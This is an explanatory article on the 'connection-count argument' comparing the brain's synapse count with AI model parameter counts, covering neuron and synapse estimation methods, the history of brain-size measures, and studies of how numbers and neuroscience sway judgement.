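# Brain connection counts and human overestimation of human intelligence in comparisons with AI

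## The argument from the number of connections

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has on the order of a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People who compare human and artificial intelligence often start with these figures and conclude that the brain must be much more intelligent because it has a hundred times as many connections as the model has parameters. This inference has no standard name, so "connection-count argument" is used here for convenience.

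Popular science writers, chip companies and some leading AI researchers make the comparison, though not always for the same purpose. It influences what people believe about how far human intelligence exceeds machine intelligence and how long machines will need to catch up.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another, and a brain's "connections" are its synapses. *Maths in a minute* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's online magazine Plus, gives a simplified account of how neurons signal. Signals reach a neuron through branching fibres called dendrites. The neuron then either fires or does not. If the signals exceed a certain threshold, it fires, sending a signal to other neurons along another fibre called the axon.

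The idea of artificial neurons began with that all-or-nothing picture. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued in 1943 that a brain cell works like a logic device, either on or off, and that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations.

An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic, not a physical object. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w, bias b and function f:

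y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, described one such neuron to Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. Its inputs are six pixels of a grey image, in two columns of three. The weights are positive for the left column and negative for the right. Suppose they are +1 and −1, the bias is zero, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the left-hand pixels are all at 0.9 and the right-hand ones at 0.1, the sum is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4, and the neuron is active. If both columns are equally bright, the sum is zero and the neuron is inactive. The neuron therefore detects a small vertical edge, and it does so only because of the values of its weights.

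The weights of a large network are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works out for every weight at once whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the output closer. It then adjusts the weights accordingly and repeats the process many times. In Hinton's example, if a network gives a picture of a bird a 55% chance of being a bird, one such adjustment should raise that to about 55.001%.

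A parameter is any number that training adjusts. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines a model's parameter count as the total of its "learnable variables or weights". Most parameters are weights on connections between artificial neurons, and a few are biases.

*Lecture 24*, from a computer vision course at the University of British Columbia, includes a small network with three inputs, four middle neurons and two output neurons. Every input connects to every middle neuron, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 connections, and every middle neuron connects to every output neuron, which makes 4 × 2 = 8. Each connection has one weight, for a total of 20 weights. Each of the six neurons also has a bias, so the network has 26 parameters.

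A fifth neuron in the middle column would add three incoming weights, two outgoing ones and a bias, for a new total of 32. The number of parameters thus grows much faster than the number of neurons. For example, two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each, fully connected, have a million weights between them. It is therefore a mistake to compare a model's parameters with the brain's neurons, and *Parameters are not neurons* criticises a popular online image for doing so. If a weight has any counterpart in the brain, it is the synapse. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters, about twice the number of neurons in a human brain but less than one five-hundredth of the number of synapses.

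The figures most often quoted for the brain are those in Scientific American's *The brain, solved*, from September 2026: more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses. The synapse count is the less certain of the two, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts it at 180 to 320 trillion. For comparison, the Scientific American article gives a fruit fly 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Heaven (2026), in *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But whats a parameter?*, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 is believed to have at least a trillion parameters and possibly as many as 7 trillion, though companies often keep the exact number secret.

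### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The brain has far more connections than any AI model.
2. A synapse and a parameter are comparable units.
3. Intelligence rises with the number of such units, even across different kinds of system.

Conclusion: humans are far more intelligent than the model.

A forecasting version adds one more premise:

4. Machines will match humans when, and only when, they match the brain's count.

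Premise 1 is a factual claim, and the round figures support it by a wide margin. Even with the highest number in Heaven's report, the brain is ahead by a factor of 14.

Premise 2 comes from the classroom. *Neural Networks*, a set of online course notes, introduces weights as "analogous to synaptic strengths" and recommends the comparison as a rough aid to intuition. In *A Bit About Neuroscience*, slides for a University of Toronto course, Guerzhoy (2016) notes under the heading "Only an Analogy" that synapses are more complicated than a single weight. People outside the classroom tend to omit this caution. In *AI computer maker Graphcore unveils 3D chip*, a press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Simon Knowles of the British chip company Graphcore calls synapses "very similar to the parameters" that an artificial network learns.

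Premise 3 has a modest form, which compares systems within one family, and an ambitious form, which compares systems across families. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory stated the modest form in 2021 when he said of models that process language, "the more parameters, the better the results" (quoted in Alcorn, *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2*). The connection-count argument depends on the ambitious form, because a brain and a language model belong to different families. Evidence from language models alone, or from brains alone, cannot establish that form.

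If intelligence depends only on the number of connections and always rises with it, the system with more connections is more intelligent, whatever it is made of. If intelligence also depends on the learning method and the amount of experience, a system with fewer connections can be more intelligent. The count then settles the order only when those other factors are equal or when the gap in connections is large enough to outweigh them. The ambitious form of the argument also has the word "far" in its conclusion, and a hundredfold lead in connections implies a large lead in intelligence only if intelligence rises steeply with the count. If each tenfold increase added the same small amount of intelligence, a hundredfold lead would add only twice that amount.

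Premise 4 claims both that reaching the brain's count is enough ("when") and that nothing smaller will do ("only when"), and either claim could be true without the other. A 2002 lecture at Sarah Lawrence College suggested an early form of the second claim, that perhaps all 100 billion neurons (the usual round figure at the time) are necessary for human-level intelligence, and that researchers focused on clever learning algorithms might be overlooking size. The human brain is evidence that some network of its size can do what people do, but it doesn't show whether a different network of the same size would, or whether a smaller one could.

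The first claim came up on StarTalk (2026), a science talk show. Co-host Chuck Nice asked Hinton whether adding connections by brute force would let a network surpass people "with no problem". Hinton replied that for several years networks had improved predictably each time their builders both made them bigger and gave them more data. He said it was an open question whether that trend was petering out.

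### Three uses of the same numbers

The most familiar use of the counts is to argue that humans are superior. *AI Isn't all that I*, a blog post from March 2026, compares the brain's 100 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses with a 2024 Intel chip system that supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. The brain has nearly 800 times as many synapses, and the post concludes that AI is not intelligent and is unlikely to become intelligent soon. That prediction depends on the "only when" half of premise 4. The Intel system is also an odd choice for the comparison, since its figures describe hardware capacity and not the size of any model that people use.

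Chip companies have used the same gap to measure how far AI has left to go. In March 2022 Toon and Knowles, in *Graphcore announces roadmap to ultra intelligence AI supercomputer*, promised a computer that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain". They credited the brain with "more than 100 trillion parameters", a description that already assumes premise 2. Knowles told AIwire (2022) that the largest networks had around a trillion parameters and so had "another two or three orders of magnitude" to go, a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also admitted that the company did not know exactly what an ultra-intelligent machine would need. By then Cerebras, a rival chipmaker, had announced a system with room for more than 120 trillion parameters. TechRadar's *The world's largest chip is creating AI networks* presented it as capable of supporting models that "outscale the human brain", but having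 room for that many parameters does not mean that anyone has trained a network that large. If the estimates for Gemini 3 are right, parameter counts had grown less than tenfold from Knowles's figure of a trillion by 2026.

*Why Brains Beat AI* also criticizes the countdown, starting from the same numbers. It attributes fears of imminent superintelligence partly to the idea that parameter counts are approaching the brain's "few hundred trillion" synapses, though on Heaven's figures they are nowhere near. The essay objects that this reasoning reduces the brain to a single dimension and leaves out, for instance, signal processing in dendrites. The objection counts against premise 2 but not against the conclusion, because if one synapse does the work of many parameters, the brain's lead is larger than the difference in raw numbers.

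Hinton draws the opposite conclusion. In 2023, he estimated that the technology underlying ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, and said that GPT-4 nonetheless knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Hamilton, 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*). In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he said this suggests that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

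Hinton accepts premise 1 and, for the sake of the comparison, premise 2, but he differs from the others on which quantity to treat as known. The blogger infers intelligence from the number of connections, whereas Hinton starts from what the model can do, compares that with its number of connections, and infers something about the quality of its learning. His reasoning works only if premise 3 is false in its ambitious form, because otherwise a system with a hundredth of the brain's connections could not hold more knowledge than the brain.

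### Two senses of intelligence

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (Burnett, 2025) responded to a news report suggesting that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain". It argued that almost anything can be more powerful than anything else if the specifics are left out. Two specific senses of "intelligence" matter for the connection-count argument.

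Intelligence can mean how many kinds of problem a system can handle, and how well. Stone's *AI versus the human brain* (2024) uses this sense when it describes artificial general intelligence as the ability to tackle a wide range of tasks, beyond the specialist one a system has trained on. *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) applies the same standard in saying that the brain can handle a much wider range of tasks than current AI.

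Intelligence can also mean how little experience a system needs to do well at an unfamiliar task. Hinton said on StarTalk that a person lives for about 2 billion seconds and has 100 trillion connections. That is about 50,000 connections per second of life. A large language model has about a trillion connections and, as he told Mounk, trillions of examples to learn from, so it has at most about one connection per example. People must learn as much as they can from relatively little experience, while models must fit a great deal of experience into relatively few connections, which Hinton calls "slightly different problems".

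A model that answers more questions than any person, having read more than any person could, scores high in the first sense and low in the second. Even in the second sense, people can disagree about where to start measuring. Hinton argued in 2023 that systems like GPT-4, once trained, learn new things very quickly. They may look like fast learners if measured from the end of training, but they look slow if measured from the random weights they started with. Anyone who claims that humans are "far more intelligent" needs to specify which of these measures they mean, because a count of connections cannot settle that.

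### Fallacy or weak proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. For example, engine size is a fair proxy for power among petrol cars of the same period. It fails for an electric car, which has no cylinders to measure and may be faster, but it is still useful for comparing those petrol cars with each other.

The connection-count argument is a fallacy when someone applies a pattern found within one kind of system to a comparison between two kinds and treats the result as settled. It is also a fallacy when someone uses the count to overrule better evidence. Giving a person and a model the same set of tasks measures the first kind of intelligence directly, and a connection count that contradicts the results adds nothing to them. Stone uses the number legitimately, reporting that the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4 and then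 immediately saying that competence is unlikely to be purely a matter of size. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) also gives the 100 trillion figure but attributes the brain's advantage over AI to massive parallelism, the ability to do many things at once.

The weaker claim that more connections give a system more room to store what it learns, other things being equal, still stands. In a discussion under *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the essay's writer defends it by arguing that parameter count seems the correct measure of learning capacity. The writer concedes that parameters and connections are not quite the same, because a network can use one weight in many places. For example, a network that repeats the six-pixel neuron from Hinton's edge detector at 100,000 positions in an image, with the same weights each time, has 600,000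 connections but only seven parameters. An objection in the same discussion is that the brain's effective number of parameters is probably below 100 trillion, because many synapses may have learned little or nothing, and the brain may make much less efficient use of those that have.

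## Why people measure intelligence by counting brain cells

People used brain size as a proxy for intelligence long before anyone could estimate how many cells or synapses a brain contains, and the habit of counting them grew out of that. Experiments on judgement suggest why numbers about the brain may persuade people more than they should, although there are also good reasons to count.

### Skulls and brain size

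Samuel George Morton (1799–1851), a Philadelphia physician, collected hundreds of human skulls from around the world. He estimated brain size by measuring each skull's internal volume, filling it with seed and later with lead shot. According to *The fault in his seeds* (2018), people used these measurements to rank races by intelligence and as a scientific justification for white superiority and slavery. The article traces Morton's methods partly to European attempts to classify races by anatomy, and partly to a wider interest in how the skull and brain relate to thought and behaviour, which included phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the head. In Paris in the 1860s, the surgeon and anthropologist Paul Broca weighed brains and argued that larger ones went with greater intelligence.

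More than a century later, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould reanalysed Morton's published figures, first in the journal *Science* and then in his book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He concluded that Morton had unconsciously skewed them to fit his racial views. Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011) remeasured the skulls and denied, in *The Mismeasure of Science*, that racism had biased Morton's figures. Weisberg and Paul (2016) then defended Gould's charge in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*.

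That dispute is about whether Morton measured accurately. Even perfect measurements would not have justified his ranking, because he also needed evidence that a group's average skull volume indicates its intelligence. Modern studies find a modest correlation between brain volume and test scores among individuals, but it is much too weak to infer one from the other. Similarly, an accurate count of brain connections is not enough to justify the conclusion people draw from it about intelligence. This similarity doesn't prove that the connection-count argument came from Morton's, since someone can compare synapses with parameters without having heard of him.

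### The origin of "100 billion neurons"

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so brain size is an awkward measure for anyone who expects humans to come first. The number of neurons is an alternative, but for decades the standard figure for humans, 100 billion, had no clear source. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) noted that textbooks and review articles usually gave it without a reference. In 2007, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed that the number was already known, but none could name an original study. "Everybody thought that everybody else had already figured this out", Herculano-Houzel said in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018).

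Earlier estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024), which says that the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) dates the consensus earlier, describing 100 billion as the accepted figure for half a century.

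The number was hard to establish because researchers counted cells in thin slices of tissue and extrapolated to the whole brain. That works well in a small, uniform region, but the density of neurons can change from one millimetre to the next. Herculano-Houzel cites a 1988 compilation of partial counts that came to about 85 billion. Substituting later counts for two regions would raise the total to more than 120 billion. The round number was therefore a plausible guess, but nobody had measured it.

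Lent had used the figure as the title of a textbook, *One Hundred Billion Neurons*. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter*, he recalls that a researcher in his laboratory asked what evidence supported it. A search found only rough estimates, between 75 and 125 billion. He and Herculano-Houzel then developed a new counting method, which led to an estimate of about 86 billion, and he added a question mark to the title of the second edition.

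The first claim usually came with a second unsupported claim, that glial cells, which support and protect neurons, outnumber them ten to one in the brain. Herculano-Houzel suspects this second claim helped spread the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, since it implied that only about a tenth of the brain's cells were neurons. In a survey she ran at a science museum in Rio de Janeiro, 60% of college-educated visitors accepted the myth.

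The neuron count was off by only about 15%, which is small compared with the hundredfold gap between synapses and parameters. It is more revealing that specialists repeated the number for so long without checking it. One reason may be that they rarely needed it. Goriely observes that most papers citing the newer figure of 86 billion mention it in the introduction and never use it again. A number can therefore become well known without anyone having shown what follows from it, and its familiarity makes it an easy choice for comparing the brain with a machine.

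### Judging an amount by the number of pieces

The numerosity heuristic is the tendency to judge an amount by its number of units while neglecting the size of each unit. Brett Pelham and two colleagues ran experiments on it in 1994. Chandon, Indaburu and Langlois describe those experiments and repeat one of them in *Why Segmented Food Portions Appear Larger* (2026).

In the original study, 48 people saw a circle, both whole and cut into nine slices, and judged how many times larger each version was than a small triangle. They judged the cut circle to be larger than the whole one when its slices lay in a row. When the slices stayed in the shape of a circle, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pelham's team also found that people estimating the value of a collection of coins relied partly on how many coins there were, and did so more when they had little time or the arithmetic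 was hard.

Chandon and colleagues repeated the circle experiment with 177 people. The circle was 2.3 times the size of the triangle, and people underestimated this ratio in every version. Their average estimate rose from 1.03 for the whole circle to 1.13 for the cut one when the slices kept their circular shape, and from 1.22 to 1.88 when the slices lay in a row.

The same team then showed 400 people photographs of two loaves of bread and asked them to compare each with a smaller reference loaf. The whole loaf weighed 504 grams and the sliced one 386 grams, but people judged the whole loaf to be 2.38 times the size of the reference and the sliced loaf 2.79 times. Offering a £2 bonus to the ten most accurate participants did not reduce the effect.

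In a later experiment, 750 people judged from photographs which of two bars contained more chocolate by weight. One bar weighed 77 grams and had 15 thick squares, and the other weighed 69 grams and had 16 thin ones. About 36% wrongly chose the lighter bar when the photographs showed the smooth undersides, compared with about 69% when the squares were visible. This is the closest parallel to the connection-count argument, which compares the number of synapses with the number of parameters without accounting for how much each one does.

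The parallel has limits. Part of the effect in these experiments came from the area the pieces covered, not from their number. When Chandon's team cut a square into pieces but kept the outline the same, going from 6 pieces to 12 raised its judged size by only 6%. In another experiment, extra pieces made no reliable difference unless there was space between them. People who compare brains with AI models are also reading numbers rather than looking at pieces.

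But written numbers can have a similar effect. The difference between 0.12 and 0.15 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilometre may look larger when the figures are written as 120 and 150 grams. *Is bigger always better?* confirmed this "unit effect" for emissions figures in car advertisements, and found that people who are good with numbers may be more prone to it. If the effect extends to brains, "100 trillion against 1 trillion" may seem a more impressive lead than "100 to 1".

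The connection-count argument depends on people overestimating an amount and also assuming that more of something makes it better. The experimental evidence for the second step is weaker. In one marketing study, 87 people saw an advertisement for a household cleaner, and those who saw five bottles rated it as more effective than those who saw one. *Data Replicada #7* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research blog Data Colada, reports three repeats of the study, each with at least 6.5 times as many people. None found a significant difference. The original researchers replied that the pandemic might have changed how people judged cleaning products, and pointed to other studies in their paper. The number of bottles pictured doesn't change the cleaner, however, whereas extra synapses might change what a brain can do. The failed repeats are therefore evidence against a general belief that more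 means better, but little evidence about what people believe about brains.

### Explanations that mention the brain

People may also believe a claim about intelligence more readily because it comes with a fact about the brain. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more convincing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study's design and reproduces one of its items.

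The item concerns the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view to consider what someone else might know. The bad explanation only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. A second version of each explanation added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This addition doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

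Weisberg's team gave good and bad explanations, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience, to 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when those explanations included irrelevant neuroscience.

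Later work mostly supports a small effect. Väth and colleagues collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people online and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect. Their own classroom data fit less well. Over the years, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and only 0.28 with the added neuroscience, while the bad one barely changed, from −0.04 to 0.07. The students rated only this item, and the results varied considerably from year to year.

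It is less clear why the neuroscience is persuasive. An early finding that a picture of a brain makes the accompanying text more credible has not held up. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, their results showed a tiny effect, compatible with zero.

In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had participants read explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, or with irrelevant neuroscience and a brain image. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that the neuroscience text raised ratings and the image added nothing. In their own study of 322 people, Weisberg and colleagues found that longer explanations were also more satisfying, although Väth and colleagues cite several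 studies in which length alone did not account for the effect of neuroscience.

People may also like explanations that refer to smaller or more basic parts. Väth and colleagues mention a study that found this preference across several sciences. That preference would fit the appeal of synapse counts, which seem to explain intelligence by referring to the brain's components.

None of these experiments on pieces or neuroscience asked people to compare a brain with an AI model. Given their results, a synapse count plausibly makes a claim about intelligence somewhat more convincing than it should be, especially to non-experts, but the experiments don't show by how much. Unlike the frontal lobe sentence, which was irrelevant by design, the number of synapses in a brain may be related to what the brain can do.

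### Good reasons to count

Counting parts is a normal way to begin studying a system. Goriely points out that chemists define the mole as a fixed number of particles and that engineers expect to catalogue the parts of a device before assembly. Neuron counts also let researchers compare species, which Herculano-Houzel considers more important than the human count.

The human brain is the only known system with human-level intelligence, so it is a natural place to look for what such intelligence requires. People can count its parts, at least roughly, without understanding how those parts work together. When no machine could attempt most human tasks, size was one of the few things people could compare. There is less reason to rely on size now that people and models can take the same tests.

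The vocabulary of AI also encourages the comparison. McCulloch and Pitts meant their 1943 model of the neuron to describe the nervous system, but computer designers soon adopted it. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann outlined the modern digital computer in 49 pages in 1945 and cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience.

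In 1958 the US Navy unveiled Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine that *The New York Times* called an electronic "brain". According to Quanta Magazine, it read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next one would appear on the left or the right. Its units were called "neurons", and it learned by adjusting the weights on the connections between them. It was inspired by psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. Because the words "neurons", "connections" and "learn" are used for both brains and machines, people can easily assume that their parts are comparable units, which is premise 2 of the connection-count argument.

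The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" and that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". One of his examples is a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires more the further the body stretches, so its firing indicates how much the maggot has stretched as well as whether it has.

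That example is a stronger objection to the 1943 model than to current AI, because most modern artificial neurons also produce graded outputs. But Stone notes that a standard artificial neuron's output depends only on its present inputs, while a biological neuron's activity also depends on its recent inputs. AI has also moved further from its biological origins. The Transmitter describes transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as strikingly unlike brains because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

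Still, artificial and biological neural networks have more in common than their names. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found layers of neurons in the visual system of cats that respond to increasingly complex features, and a simplified version of that arrangement became central to networks that recognise images. More recently, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team found similarities between how artificial networks and human brains process sentences. Such findings justify comparing what the two systems compute, but they don't establish how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse.

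## What the counts measure: neurons, synapses and parameters

To compare a brain with an AI model by their connections, people need a count of the brain's synapses, a count of the model's parameters, and a figure for how many parameters correspond to one synapse. The parameter count is exact because the model's developers choose it, but researchers have to derive the synapse count from other estimates, starting with the number of neurons.

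### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent published the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting brain cells that avoids the uneven density that makes thin slices unreliable. Researchers preserve the brain, separate it into regions such as the cortex and the cerebellum, and grind each region in a detergent that dissolves cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They then shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so that a small sample can represent the whole region.

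They then stain the DNA with a fluorescent dye and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes taking four samples from each batch and counting 60 to 300 nuclei in no more than 100 nanolitres of each. If the samples average 100 nuclei per 100 nanolitres, or a million per millilitre, half a litre of soup contains 500 million nuclei. To find out how many belong to neurons, researchers add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons. If the antibody marks 40% of the nuclei, the region has 200 million neurons.

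*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* notes that the method is accurate only if no cells are lost and each cell has exactly one nucleus. The antibody also misses a few kinds of neuron, such as the mitral cells involved in smell. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that these neurons are too few to affect the totals, and reports that the method agrees with well-executed counts from brain slices.

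Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, applied the method to the brains of four men. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and 84.6 billion other cells.

### Four men and five women

Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, accepted the method but asked what researchers can conclude about people in general from four brains. The 2009 paper gave only the average, standard deviation, lowest count and highest count. From these, Goriely worked out the two missing counts, which gave the full set: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons.

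He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average. If the sample has n members, mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t × s/√n

where t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182, so the margin is 3.182 × 8.1/2, or about 12.9 billion, and the interval runs from about 73 to 99 billion. This is a range for the average man, and individual men vary more. The same assumptions give a 95% range of about 57 to 115 billion for one further man's brain.

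The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find came from Lent's group in 2013. It covered five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment, who had between 62.1 and 72.1 billion neurons. Their average was 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. That interval barely touches the men's, and the highest count among the women is below the lowest among the men.

Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would raise it to about 79 billion. But mass showed no clear relation to neuron number among the five women. Age is another possibility, although researchers now think healthy people lose few cortical neurons as they get older. The two research groups may also have made different systematic errors, for example in dissection.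 Goriely concluded that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

Lent, who worked on both counts, replied in a letter to the same journal, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He responded to the criticism of the small samples by stressing how difficult it is to study human brains after death. He argued that good estimates matter for understanding development and disease, but recommended caution in using them. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, also replied. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he agreed that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but defended the search for rough estimates and ranges.

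Lent and Goriely disagree less than Lent's title suggests. Goriely is right that 86 billion is the average neuron count of four men and that the data do not justify its apparent precision. Lent's "around 86 billion" is defensible if "around" allows an error of about a quarter. The dispute hardly matters for the connection-count argument, because the highest of the nine counts is only about one and a half times the lowest.

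### From neurons to synapses

Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. According to BioNumbers, a Harvard database, the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, 80% of the total, but only 10% of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, which people usually associate with thinking, makes up 82% of the mass but has about 16 billion neurons, or 19%. The remaining regions together have fewer than a billion.

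The figure for the cortex is also an average over people whose counts vary widely. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons. In each study, some people had about twice as many as others.

Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with a method used on the fruit fly would take 17 million years. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, for which Nowinski found published values from 1,000 to about 30,000. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 gives 86 trillion synapses and an average of 10,000 gives 860 trillion. These different averages are the main reason totals range from about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) to a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The familiar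 figure of 100 trillion is at the low end, and *Special Delivery*, Aberlin's article in The Scientist, gives a quadrillion.

Using one average number of synapses per neuron for the whole brain is risky because neurons differ so much. The granule cells that make up most of the cerebellum's neurons have only a handful of synapses each, while its Purkinje cells can have up to 200,000. AI Impacts suspects that a widely quoted total of 700 trillion synapses comes from overlooking such differences. The apparent source of that total estimated 7,000 synapses per neuron for the roughly 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Someone seems to have applied that average to all 100 billion neurons in the brain.

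Used correctly, the same average gives 20 billion neurons × 7,000 synapses per neuron = 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex. AI Impacts scaled this up to the whole brain in two ways. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume, so if synapses are spread evenly by volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many, or 180 trillion. The neocortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many, or 320 trillion. AI Impacts gives these two figures as its range.

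Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. This is correct if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron sends signals and those where it receives them. If it includes only the receiving ones, each synapse is already counted once and halving makes the total too low.

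None of this weakens premise 1, since most of the uncertainty is on the high side. With a quadrillion synapses and a trillion parameters, the ratio is 1,000. But "a hundred times as many" is only one value from a wide range.

### How much a synapse can store

Premise 2 treats a synapse and a parameter as comparable units. One way to test this is to compare how much information each can store. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A synapse that can only be weak or strong stores one bit, and one with 16 distinguishable strengths stores four.

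In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many distinguishable strengths synapses have in the rat hippocampus, a region important for forming memories. They measured size because stronger synapses are larger. Most of these synapses are on spines, tiny outgrowths of the receiving neuron's dendrites, and the volume of a spine's head is a good guide to its synapse's strength.

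The main data came from an electron microscope reconstruction of a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. In a few places, the same axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have the same history of incoming signals and of activity in the receiving cell. If experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, they should be the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. The paired spine heads were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8%, while spine heads in general varied in size by a factor of 60.

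The team then calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which requires each size to be about 17% larger than the one before. Since 1.17 to the 26th power is about 60, there is room for 26 sizes. The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits.

The same laboratory later lowered the figure slightly. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spine heads from the same block into bins and found 24 distinguishable sizes. A synapse would store 4.6 bits if all 24 were equally common, but they are not, which reduces the amount to 4.1 bits. The older method tended to overestimate because it assumed that spines filled the whole range without gaps. It was also sensitive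 to outliers. Adding one very large spine from another rat raised its count to 39 sizes, while the new method's count rose only from 24 to 25.

Other regions and methods give lower numbers. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports five distinguishable sizes, or 2 bits, in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) estimates 2 to 3 bits from the volume or surface area of a spine, using published measurements from several mammals, including humans.

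Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, give a reason to lower the estimate of stored information further for some synapses. They mapped connections among 334 neurons of one type in the visual cortex of a mouse and found 160 cases in which one neuron formed exactly two synapses on another. The synapse sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either small or large, with some continuous variation added. When one synapse in a pair was large, the other usually was too, but the continuous variation did not match. If only the matching part records what the animal has learned, such a synapse stores at most about one bit. The division into small and large disappeared when the team included other kinds of cortical synapse, so this limit may not hold for the cortex in general.

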